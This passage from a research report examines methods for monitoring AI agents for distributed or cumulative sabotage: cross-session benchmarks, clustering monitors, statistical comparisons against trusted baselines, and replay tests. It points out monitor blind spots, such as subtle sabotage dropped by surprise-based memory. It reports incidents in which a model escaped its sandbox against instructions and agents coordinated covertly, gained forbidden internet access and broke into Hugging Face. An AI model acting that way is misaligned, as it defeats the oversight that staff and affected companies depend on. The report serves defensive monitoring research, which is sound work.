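The per-session reader judges one session at a time against the agent's policy and flags the scenario if it flags any session. The full-log reader receives all the messages in chronological order in one long prompt and gives a single verdict.

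The ranked-memory reader sees only a selection of at most 50 message fragments. The selection works as follows:

1. For each of the seven roles, a language model writes example sentences that comply with the policy. Software converts them into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
2. The software fits a bell-shaped distribution to these embeddings. It sets a threshold at the distance from the centre that 90% of the compliant examples fall within, adjusting for how widely they spread in each direction.
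3. Each new message gets a surprise score based on its distance from the centre. The memory keeps the message only if the score exceeds the threshold, and gives it a weight equal to the excess.
4. If the memory holds more than 50 entries, the software merges similar ones.
5. The language model reads the remaining messages, with the highest weight first.

In the results table, precision is the share of flagged scenarios that were attacks, calculated here from the paper's counts. Azarafrooz uses "precision" to mean the share of benign scenarios that a reader does not flag, which was 57%, 75% and 89% for the three readers.

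| | Per-session reader | Full-log reader | Ranked-memory reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall), dilution set | 26 of 26 (100%) | 23 of 26 (88%) | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| Detection rate (recall), cross-session set | 14 of 26 (54%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| Precision, dilution set | 68% | 77% | 89% |
| Precision, cross-session set | 54% | 65% | 86% |
| False-positive rate, ordinary work | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
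| False-positive rate, confusable work | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The precision figures would be much lower in normal use, because attacks make up almost half of the scenarios here. The zeros for ordinary work are also limited evidence of a low false-positive rate. With only 14 scenarios, a reader whose true false-positive rate was 19% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

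### Why the full log was not enough

The per-session reader and the full-log reader each lost nearly half of their detections on the cross-session set. The per-session reader's decline was almost guaranteed, because sessions were reworded until that reader stopped flagging them or the attempts ran out. The full-log reader's decline is more informative, because it had access to every part of the attack but still missed ten scenarios it had caught before and caught no new ones.

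The longest log took up only 14.8% of the model's context window, and the average was 5.1%, so the software never had to cut anything, and lack of space doesn't explain the failures. Azarafrooz attributes them to dilution, meaning that a few suspicious messages lose their effect among many ordinary ones. This fits the results on the dilution set, where the per-session reader caught all three attacks that the full-log reader missed.

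Dilution is a weaker explanation for the ten further misses. The benign sessions were the same in both sets, and only the wording of the attack sessions had changed, so the rewording must have contributed. Azarafrooz points to six attacks in the cross-session set that the per-session reader caught and the full-log reader missed. But the per-session reader had a separate chance to flag each of about 24 sessions, and it raised more false alarms. Part of its advantage on those six attacks may therefore come from flagging sessions more readily. Repeating the test without the benign sessions in the log would help separate the two explanations.

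Seeing the sessions together helped with some attacks. The full-log reader caught five of the 12 attacks in the cross-session set that the per-session reader missed. In those five, repeated details such as user names and tool calls still connected the sessions after the rewording. The two readers together caught 19 attacks. The ranked-memory reader alone also caught 19, with fewer false alarms, and all three together caught 21.

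*The Oversight Gap* also gives some support to the idea that selecting evidence works better than supplying more of it. It reports that a monitor that tracked suspicious links between successive code changes detected attacks spread over those changes substantially better than monitors that just read more of the history.

### How far to trust the ranked memory

The ranked-memory reader's lead over the full-log reader on the cross-session set is promising but could be due to chance. The two gave different verdicts on eight attacks, and the ranked-memory reader was right about seven. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 54% to 86% for the ranked-memory reader and 32% to 68% for the full-log reader. Azarafrooz advises treating all the figures as directional.

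The cause of the advantage is also unclear. The attack scenarios contain 22 to 40 messages, so a memory with 50 places could have held all of them. The size limit therefore can't explain the improvement on those attacks. The remaining possible explanations are the surprise threshold, the order of the messages and the instructions, which Azarafrooz adapted to the shorter input. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a memory has to discard evidence to make room, as any monitor that runs for months would.

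The selection sometimes removed what was needed. In one identity-switching attack, the full-log reader succeeded and the ranked-memory reader failed, apparently because the reworded messages no longer ranked as surprising. This would be a serious weakness in monitoring for cumulative sabotage. A subtle bug or a plausible note about faulty sensors is useful to a saboteur because it looks normal, so a memory that keeps only unusual text would probably discard it, though one organised around files and their origins might keep it.

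All the language models that judged or reworded sessions came from the Claude family, and Azarafrooz wrote the instructions without trying to optimise them. Other models or better instructions could change the ranking. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, a security company that publishes an agent plugin with a similar memory, so independent replication would be especially useful. The data are public, but the paper came without the code for generating them or running the evaluation.

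### The cost of keeping a memory up to date

A monitor that checks each new message has to reread its memory every time. Language-model software can reduce the computation this takes by storing intermediate results for text it has already processed. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the software reuses those results up to the first difference and recomputes everything after it. A memory that keeps changing near the top therefore takes much more computation to reread, even if most entries stay the same.

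Azarafrooz measures this with the coreset stability rate, the share of the ordered memory, counting from the top, that stays unchanged from one check to the next. If a new fragment enters a 50-entry memory in 20th place, the first 19 entries are reusable and the rate is 38%. At a rate of 50%, the software recomputes half of the memory at each check, compared with a twentieth at 95%, so it needs about ten times as much computation. A company can track the rate during normal operation because calculating it doesn't require knowing which sessions are attacks. In the experiment, the ranked memory's rate averaged 44%.

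The benchmark's overall score combines detection and cost:

CSTM = 0.7 × F1 + 0.3 × stability rate.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of benign scenarios left alone, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. On the dilution set, the full-log reader scored 0.87 overall and the ranked-memory reader 0.78, although the ranked-memory reader detected more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. The full-log reader scored higher because it has no memory to rank, and the overall score's formula gives it a perfect stability rate by default. F1 alone is the fairer comparison. The ranked-memory reader has the higher F1 on both the dilution set (0.93 to 0.81) and the cross-session set (0.80 to 0.60).

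Both readers gave their verdicts after processing a whole scenario, so the results don't show that either would have stopped an attack in time. This limitation matters less for cumulative sabotage, where the harm builds up slowly and a nightly check may be soon enough. If so, the cost of checking after every message would matter less too.

### Outside attackers and sabotaging agents

The most important limit on what CSTM-Bench says about sabotage is where the bad intention comes from. Its readers look for an attacker's plan in the messages that users send. Azarafrooz defends this choice with an argument from information theory. Let G be the attacker's goal, R the request, E what the agent then does and L the log of events. If each stage depends on the goal only through the stage before it, then

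I(G; R) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L),

where I is again mutual information. Each stage can lose information about the goal but can't add any, so a monitor should read the requests.

The argument leads to the opposite conclusion for a sabotaging agent. The goal is the agent's own, so a monitor that reads only an honest user's requests would find no evidence of it. The evidence first appears in the agent's reasoning and actions. The general design could still apply if the memory stored the agent's actions instead of users' messages, but the detection rates can't be carried over.

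### Finding the sessions that belong together

CSTM-Bench gives each reader a set of sessions that already belong together. A company with millions of sessions would first have to find which ones do. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes a system for investigating intruders, specifies one possible rule but does not implement it. The rule compares sessions that share an identity or credentials, and gives a pair a higher score if they are close in time and their events form a plausible sequence, such as listing files and then retrieving them. Sessions that score above a threshold become one case. For sabotage, a shared identity would be a poor guide because thousands of sessions may run the same model, and shared files would narrow the search more.

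Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a system that links sessions by their content to catch attackers who divide a harmful task among several user accounts. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then places the request in the nearest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. If the request scores high, or its cluster has collected several moderately suspicious requests from other accounts, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. Comparing each request with the centres of the clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript.

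The researchers hid 50 attack tasks in ordinary coding and web-browsing transcripts, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. The standard monitor caught essentially all attacks within a single context at a 5% false-positive rate, but only about a fifth of attacks divided across contexts at modest false-positive rates. Clustering made detection about 30% earlier, measured by the number of steps the attacker completed. This figure includes attacks that a monitor missed, which the researchers counted as lasting to the end. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

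The advantage shrank as the amount of benign traffic grew, which is a concern for companies because they have far more traffic than any simulation does. Clustering by content also suits some kinds of sabotage better than others. It might group many small flaws in similar data-cleaning scripts, but it would probably not connect Monday's note about sensors with Thursday's statistical analysis, because the two sessions look so different.

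In *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying misconduct by the agent itself. According to *The Oversight Gap*, they use the theory of hyperproperties to argue that judges that see one trace at a time provably miss failures visible only across traces. They then combine evidence from sets of 10 to 600 traces to detect distributed abuse and reward hacking. They work with existing traces, whereas Xu reran requests under changed conditions. A company would mostly have existing traces to work with, since rerunning weeks of research would be expensive. But without a controlled comparison, it is harder to tell whether a pattern comes from the agent's intentions or from the work it happened to receive.

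### Summaries of many interactions

Before these experiments, Anthropic was using a simpler method to find harm across interactions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company monitored a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Hundreds of these requests might show which it is, even though a single one doesn't.

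The method first uses a language model to summarize what the user wanted and what happened in each interaction. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and its summary is a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, then go into one prompt, and the model writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the possible harm and cites particular interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the pattern looks suspicious, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful safeguard because the cited interactions alone could make the user's activity look worse than it was.

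Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues found it harder to evaluate the reports on overall patterns. They tested the harm ratings against human judgements but published no detection or false-positive rates. They found that the system could flag harms not listed in its instructions, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they saw was a small amount of advertising spam.

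The same method could group an agent's sessions by project instead of by user. A report might then show that the agent's corrections to the data always weaken the same result, even if each correction has a reasonable explanation. This would work only if the summaries mention the corrections. The staff who judged how complete the summaries were looked for misuse by users rather than for such details.

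## Comparing outputs with past behaviour and trusted baselines

A pattern in which an agent's data corrections always weaken the same result is suspicious only if an honest agent's corrections would not do the same. To judge that, a monitor needs a reference, meaning a record of how honest work turns out on comparable tasks. There are six main candidates.

| Reference | Sabotage it could expose | Sabotage it would miss |
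|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | A rise in errors after an update or on a new project | Sabotage that began on the first day |
| Similar agents | One agent that behaves unlike the rest | Sabotage by every copy of the same model |
| A weaker trusted model | Work worse than the weaker model's | Work that beats the weaker model's but falls short of the agent's ability |
| Human work | Failures on tasks that people find routine | Underperformance where an honest agent would beat people |
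| Tasks with known answers | Wrong answers, with no doubt about the grading | Poor work on open-ended tasks |
| A second run of the same task | Results that depend on something that should not matter | Sabotage that is equally common in both runs |

An agent's own past is the easiest reference to obtain, because the company already has the records and the tasks tend to be similar. However, comparing an agent with its past can only reveal changes in behaviour. An honest new version of a model should make fewer errors than the previous one, so a version that makes just as many may be underperforming even though the record looks steady. A reference that the monitor keeps updating can also hide a slow decline, so a company should keep the original record as well.

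Comparing an agent with its peers can single out one that has picked up corrupted instructions or notes. The comparison works poorly when the peers are copies of the same model, because they share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A bad goal that came from training would probably affect all of them, so none would stand out.

Human work provides a baseline that no AI model has influenced. But people are slow and expensive, and few companies have thousands of human results on the tasks they now give to agents. People also make different mistakes than agents do. An honest agent might write cleaner code than an engineer and still misread a request the engineer would have easily understood.

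### From records to a two-sample test

Some of these comparisons need only a count of errors. Anomaly detection compares whole distributions of output, usually in four steps:

1. Collect two samples of work, one from the reference and one from the monitored agent, on tasks that are as similar as possible.
2. Turn each piece of work into features, such as the kind of error it contains or the tools the agent used.
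3. Calculate how far apart the two samples are.
4. Work out how often two samples from a single source would differ that much by chance.

The choice of features limits what the test can find. *Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on agents that change over long use, combines 12 measures into one index, including how often the agent calls each tool, in what order and with what values, and how similar its answers to equivalent requests are, as measured with text embeddings. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses ten features that do not name any tool, such as the length of the trajectory and the share of calls that write data. Features like these allow comparisons between agents with different tools, but they would reveal little about a subtle bug in a script of normal length. Another option is to use token probabilities, which measure how predictable the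 agent's text is to a reference model.

Suppose the 6% agent makes all its deliberate errors by dropping inconvenient data. Honest agents also drop inconvenient data, but this accounts for only a tenth of their errors. A monitor sorts 200 errors from a trusted baseline and 200 from the agent into three kinds.

| Kind of error | Trusted baseline | Monitored agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped data | 20 | 50 |
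| Wrong formula | 100 | 83 |
| Misread file | 80 | 67 |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common measure of the distance between two samples. It compares how similar items are within each sample with how similar they are across the two. The rule for scoring similarity is called a kernel. The simplest kernel gives 1 to two errors of the same kind and 0 to any other pair, so the average similarity is the chance that two randomly drawn errors match. That chance is 0.42 within the baseline, 0.347 within the agent's errors and 0.3665 across the two. The squared MMD is

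0.42 + 0.347 − 2 × 0.3665 = 0.034.

A permutation test shows whether a distance of 0.034 is larger than chance would usually produce. Software pools the 400 errors, splits them randomly into two groups of 200 and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. Fewer than 1% of these random splits would reach 0.034, so the agent's mix of errors probably differs from the baseline's. The agent also made errors at a higher rate, reaching 200 in about 3,300 tasks while the baseline took 4,000. This is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce such a gap about 3% of the time. But comparing the kinds of error helps only because this saboteur favours one kind. If its deliberate errors had the same mix as honest ones, the test could not detect them, however many there were.

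A trained classifier can replace the distance measure. The monitor trains it on half the records to tell which source each one came from, then tests it on the other half. If the sources don't differ, the classifier will be right about half the time. Getting 550 of 1,000 held-out records right would be more than three standard errors above that. A classifier can find differences that nobody thought to list, but it will use any difference available, including project names and dates.

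Measuring a single distance between all outputs and the baseline can hide a change that affects only a few kinds of task. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values so that a few strong results can still affect the outcome. The same approach could help detect a saboteur that spoils only one type of experiment.

### Tests that detect a changed model

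Researchers have developed these tests furthest for a different purpose, to verify that an online service is running the AI model it advertises. Customers have reason to check because a provider can save money by substituting a compressed or cheaper model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had services continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and compared the results with the original model's. Small samples of long answers contain few exact matches, so the test instead counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With about 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each source, it detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a 5% false-positive rate. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. It could also detect extra training on computer code, even though the test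 passages came from Wikipedia. The method can also test for change over time by using a service's own earlier output as the reference.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tested whether answers from an LLM service matched those from a trusted copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, they took one answer from the service and 100 from the trusted copy. They scored every answer by how predictable the trusted copy found it and ranked the service's answer among the trusted copy's. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The researchers varied the share of the service's answers that came from a compressed version of the model and averaged the detection rate over all shares from zero to 100%. For versions with weights rounded to 4 bits, the average was 39% to 64%. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models, it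 was about 5%, no better than the false-positive rate.

Some services also report the probabilities behind each token, which reveal much smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a single letter as the prompt and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply, using ten replies from each source. Across 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, their method reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues, and it could detect a single step of extra training. They then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

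Most services don't report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because even a tiny change in the model can change which token it favours. The method performed about as well as tracking probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

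The test closest to agent monitoring uses tool choices. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*AgentProv*, 2026) offered models several tools that could do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which one they picked. They compared the choices using the same kind of MMD and permutation test as in the example of the 400 errors. The table gives the share of 630 pairs of different models that the test distinguished, for different numbers of situations and repetitions per situation.

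| Situations | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 25 repeats | 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 67% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 92% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 66% | 94% | 99.8% | 100% |

These impressive results mostly concern changes that affect nearly all of a model's output. A model that sabotages one task in a hundred may behave exactly like an honest model on the other 99. When Wang and colleagues mixed answers from two models, their test with 1,000 queries no longer found a difference once half the answers came from the genuine model. The auditors could also give both sources identical prompts, whereas a company's agents rarely do the same task twice. The tests are more useful in a supporting role, to confirm that the model now in use is still the one whose past record serves as the reference.

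### Why a difference is not evidence of intent

A two-sample test shows only that two sources differ, not why they differ. It also doesn't show that the difference is harmful, since an agent that has improved will fail the test too.

Trivial differences can trigger these tests. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged one service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of its answers. When they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before a user's request. Over 15 such comparisons, the MMD test on text wrongly reported a different model in 67%, the rank test in 53%, and the test based on tool choices in 7% (one case). The designers of the tool-choice test still warn that a positive result does not prove misconduct.

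Larger innocent changes happen too. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor that compared the model with its past behaviour might have detected the drop in quality, but it would have been a mistake to treat that drop as sabotage. When researchers asked some of the services about suspected changes, none gave an explanation, and the statistics alone could not distinguish a new model from new hardware.

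One response is to compare the agent with every honest configuration instead of a single one. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) ran a trusted copy of a model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, such as different levels of randomness, and set the alarm so that each would trigger it at most about 5% of the time. The test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of trials when one group of settings that real providers use was left out, and in at most 3.5% when that group was included.

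This protection makes small changes harder to see. With the alarm recalibrated in the same way and 200 requests, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected a service that took 10% of its short answers from another model. The new test did much better, with a median detection rate of 99% over 16 combinations of models and request types. But it struggled when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. For one such substitute and short answers, it achieved these detection rates:

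| Share of answers from the older model | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |

An agent that performs badly on one day in a hundred would be harder to detect than anything in this table, whether it is honest or a saboteur. Another way to allow for innocent variation is to set a tolerance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives the same prompts to an old and a new model, scores both on a chosen behaviour, and uses a betting-based statistical test to check whether they differ by more than an agreed amount. The tolerance prevents alarms over trivial differences, but it also lets sabotage go undetected if the resulting difference stays within that amount.

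The absence of an alarm doesn't establish honesty either, because a small sample will miss most differences. Positive evidence that two sources are close requires a test that assumes a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) takes this approach. For a saboteur whose rate is one percentage point above the honest rate, the smallest difference that counts as meaningful would have to be less than one point, so the test would again need a very large sample.

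Reading the unusual trajectories can suggest a motive but rarely establishes one. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) collected 600 runs in which agents exceeded what they were allowed to do. Three language models judged whether the first unauthorized step in each run advanced the task or looked like a mistake. The paper states that these labels are not evidence of hidden intent, and the same caution applies to a monitor's explanations of its own alarms.

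### The price of an estimated baseline

The earlier error counts assumed that a monitor knew the honest error rate exactly. In practice, a company estimates it from a sample of trusted work, and the random variation in that sample adds to the variation in the agent's results. To keep false alarms at 1% and detection at 90%, the gap of one percentage point again has to equal 3.61 standard errors, but the standard error now includes both samples:

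0.01 = 3.61 × √((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / n).

This gives n ≈ 13,500, so the company needs 13,500 tasks from the trusted source and another 13,500 from the agent. If the honest rate were known, it would need only 6,600 tasks, all from the agent. The agent makes about 135 deliberate errors in 13,500 tasks, compared with 66 in 6,600. Detecting a rate of 5.5% would take about 52,000 tasks in each sample.

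A larger trusted baseline reduces the number of tasks the test needs from the agent, up to a point. With 100,000 trusted tasks, it needs only about 7,000 from the agent. No number of tasks from the agent would be enough if the baseline had fewer than about 6,000 tasks, because the uncertainty about honest work would be too large.

Sampling error in the baseline also affects every later test. A sample of 10,000 trusted tasks has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, so it could easily put the honest rate at 4.8% when the true rate is 5%. If the monitor treats 4.8% as exact, it will eventually flag every honest agent, because a 0.2-point excess becomes statistically significant after enough tasks.

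Giving both sources the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Some tasks are hard for both sources, and comparing results task by task removes that shared variation. If the two sources' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, about 6,800 matched tasks are enough. But each task has to be done twice, and the trusted source has to be able to do the work.

### When the trusted model is less capable

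The second condition is serious because the models people trust most are often older and weaker than the ones they want to monitor. The weaker model may also have received easier work. In this invented example, the monitored agent is honest and outperforms the trusted model at both levels of difficulty.

| Tasks | Trusted model's error rate | Agent's error rate | Share of trusted model's work | Share of agent's work |
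|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 2% | 90% | 50% |
| Hard | 15% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| All | 4.2% | 6% | | |

The overall rates make the agent look like a saboteur only because it does more of the hard tasks. Comparing it with the trusted model within each level of difficulty corrects this. The difficulty estimates must not come from the agent's own failures, or the tasks it sabotaged would be rated as hard and the sabotage would look like ordinary failure. Better sources are the trusted model's results or the time people need for the task.

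Adjusting for difficulty cannot remove the gap in ability between the agent and the trusted model. If the agent raised its error rates by a fifth, to 2.4% and 12%, it would still make fewer errors than the trusted model at both difficulty levels. The comparison sets a minimum standard, and a capable saboteur can stay well above it. Testing for any difference at all would be no better, since Wang and colleagues could tell apart all 630 pairs of models, none of which were suspected of sabotage.

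Comparison with the weaker model is more informative about where the agent falls short. In the example, the honest agent makes a third fewer errors than the trusted model at both levels. Suppose another agent makes a third fewer in most fields but twice as many in safety research. Difficulty would not explain this well, because the trusted model did the same safety research tasks and made half as many errors. The comparison could therefore expose the saboteur that makes all its deliberate errors in safety research, but not one that errs slightly too often everywhere, because no field would stand out.

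The argument assumes that an honest agent's lead is similar in every field. Real models improve unevenly, often because some fields offer more training data. A company can check the assumption by measuring how much the leads of earlier models varied between fields. If they varied widely, only a large drop in one field would be strong evidence of sabotage.

### Tasks with known answers

A company can avoid unreliable grading by mixing tasks with verified answers into the agent's normal work, but the monitor still needs another reference for how often an honest agent would get those tasks wrong. Verified answers are most useful for tasks the agent has already solved many times, since repeated failures on those would be surprising.

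The test tasks must be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, and they become less useful as people reuse them. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some test prompts private and regularly writing new ones. Writing a new prompt is easy when the test is a choice between calendar tools, but much harder when it is a research project, which might take an expert weeks to prepare and may have no single right answer.

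A monitor can also fail to use a correct answer it has been given. In the data-leak tests in *The Oversight Gap*, six language models acting as monitors were given the correct value but averaged only 68.2% balanced accuracy, and one scored 49%. When Xu added an explicit rule to compare the assistant's value with the correct one and block the answer if they differed, all six scored 100%. For such a simple comparison, a short program would be safer than a language model.

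### Running the task again

Often nobody knows the correct answer in advance, but it is sometimes possible to compare the output with a replay instead. Xu's experiment replayed a customer's request after changing another customer's private data. If the answer also changed, it depended on data that should not have influenced it.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
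|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with the second run imagined |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the stored correct answer | 68.2% | 100% |

Telling the monitors to imagine the second run did not help. They usually repeated the value from the first run, and their predictions matched the real second run only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible values.

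The rule helped almost as much as the extra run, but its benefit varied. Xu repeated the test for sycophancy, with a second run in which the user stated the opposite opinion. With two runs and a rule, models averaged 83.9% and ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o scored 89% with the rule and 99% without it. A company would therefore have to test each monitor on each property it wants to check.

More replays help when a difference might not show up the first time. In another experiment, the other customer's value was a new random choice among four in every run. A leak then goes unnoticed only if all k runs happen to draw the same value, which has a probability of 4^(1−k). The best possible balanced accuracy is

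½ [1 + (1 − 4^(1−k))].

| Balanced accuracy | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that compared only the requested value | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Monitors told to look for any difference | 78.9% | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| Best possible | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

(With 2 and 4 runs, the narrower comparison slightly exceeded the limit because of sampling variation.)

Detecting sabotage would usually take many more runs, because sabotage changes the chance of an error rather than a fixed answer. Xu proves that the number of replays needed then grows with the inverse square of the difference in error rates. Suppose a company gives an agent the same coding task in two settings, once as part of a safety project and once as part of an ordinary product. If the agent fails 5% of the time in one setting and 50% in the other, about 25 runs in each would meet the earlier standards for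 false alarms and detection. If the rates are 5% and 6%, each setting needs 13,500 runs. Repeating the task with the same random seed, which *DiFR* (2025) contrasts with testing distributions, can remove some of the variation. But once two long runs diverge at a single token, everything after it may differ.

Replaying a task with one condition changed gives better evidence of motive than any comparison with past behaviour, because the company chose what changed. But the company still has to guess which condition matters to the agent. A saboteur that spoils both versions equally often would show no difference, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Repeating the task unchanged can show that the agent is able to do it, which is part of what makes an error deliberate, although an honest agent also sometimes fails at tasks it can do.

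### What to compare

Two honest runs of the same task almost never produce identical text, so the monitor needs a rule for which differences matter. Checking more kinds of difference catches harm that a narrower check would miss, but it also flags more harmless variation.

Xu measured both problems by adding a second place in the answer where private data might appear, a detail the assistant mentioned in passing.

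| What the monitor compared | Leaks detected in the requested field | Leaks detected in the passing detail | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested field | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

No model struck a good balance between detecting leaks and avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o came closest by not applying the broad instruction literally. It flagged only 6% of clean cases but detected only 40% of the leaks in the passing detail.

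The trade-off gets worse as the output has more features to compare. Suppose an agent's work has 100 features, each with a 5% chance of differing between two honest runs, and the sabotage is equally likely to affect any one of them. Comparing ten features would flag about 40% of honest pairs (1 − 0.95^10) and would usually leave out the sabotaged feature. According to Xu's formula, comparing about 20 is best, but balanced accuracy is still only about 54%.

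Reducing harmless variation works better than searching for the ideal number of features. If each feature differed between honest runs only 0.5% of the time, the monitor could compare all 100 and reach about 80%. One way to reduce the variation is to compare meaning instead of wording. For a data analysis, the monitor might extract each run's excluded days, statistical test and conclusion, and ignore how the code looks.

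*DriftGuard* (2026), which looks for agents misled by their stored memory, compares pairs of runs in this way. It checks whether the next action uses the same tool, arguments and structure, then separately checks whether any difference affects security or the outcome of the task. The separation is useful because a changed plan may be harmless. For research sabotage, though, nobody may be able to judge the outcome. Two runs may propose different but reasonable experiments, and it could take months to learn that one of them was never going to work.

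## What monitoring inside AI companies has found

Companies that monitor their own agents get good evidence of what agents do in real work, but they can't easily tell how much their monitors miss because they don't know which trajectories contain sabotage. Much of the public record comes from OpenAI, which published several accounts of its monitoring in 2026.

### Tens of millions of coding trajectories

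In March 2026, OpenAI described a system it used to review its staff's use of coding agents. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything each agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. A researcher who worked on the system said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had run for five months and read tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the monitor.

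OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, as well as others they hadn't reported. This 100% detection rate applies only to misconduct that people notice. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, 100 times conspicuously and 900 times in ways that look like ordinary mistakes. If employees report 40 of the conspicuous cases and the monitor flags all 100 but none of the others, it has caught every reported case but only a tenth of the misconduct.

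### A monitor that can pause a session

The next disclosure, in July 2026, concerned a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour, so the company suspended access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards.

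The new monitor reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. In one of these, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason.

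The test has two weaknesses. A replayed model may act differently than it did in the original run, so a replay without an alert could mean that the model behaved well that time. Filtering by severity also works poorly for cumulative sabotage, because each act is minor. A thousand small failures across a thousand sessions could do more damage than one serious act, but a monitor that pauses one session at a time doesn't add them up. The user who reviews a paused session doesn't either, because users usually see only their own sessions.

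### The Hugging Face incident

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test on isolated machines. Many of them, stuck on their tasks, used shared infrastructure to exchange messages and reach the internet, where they looked for solutions. These are the main dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

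| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access it should not have |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices message-board activity and internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild the message board after OpenAI's repairs erase it |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
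| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

The alert came 68 days after the first note. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors already covered many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but they did not run on these tests. The incident is therefore evidence of a gap in coverage, but it does not show how well the monitors would have worked on the transcripts. It also shows that noticing something is not enough, since the staff who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

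METR and Redwood Research, another outside group that studies AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

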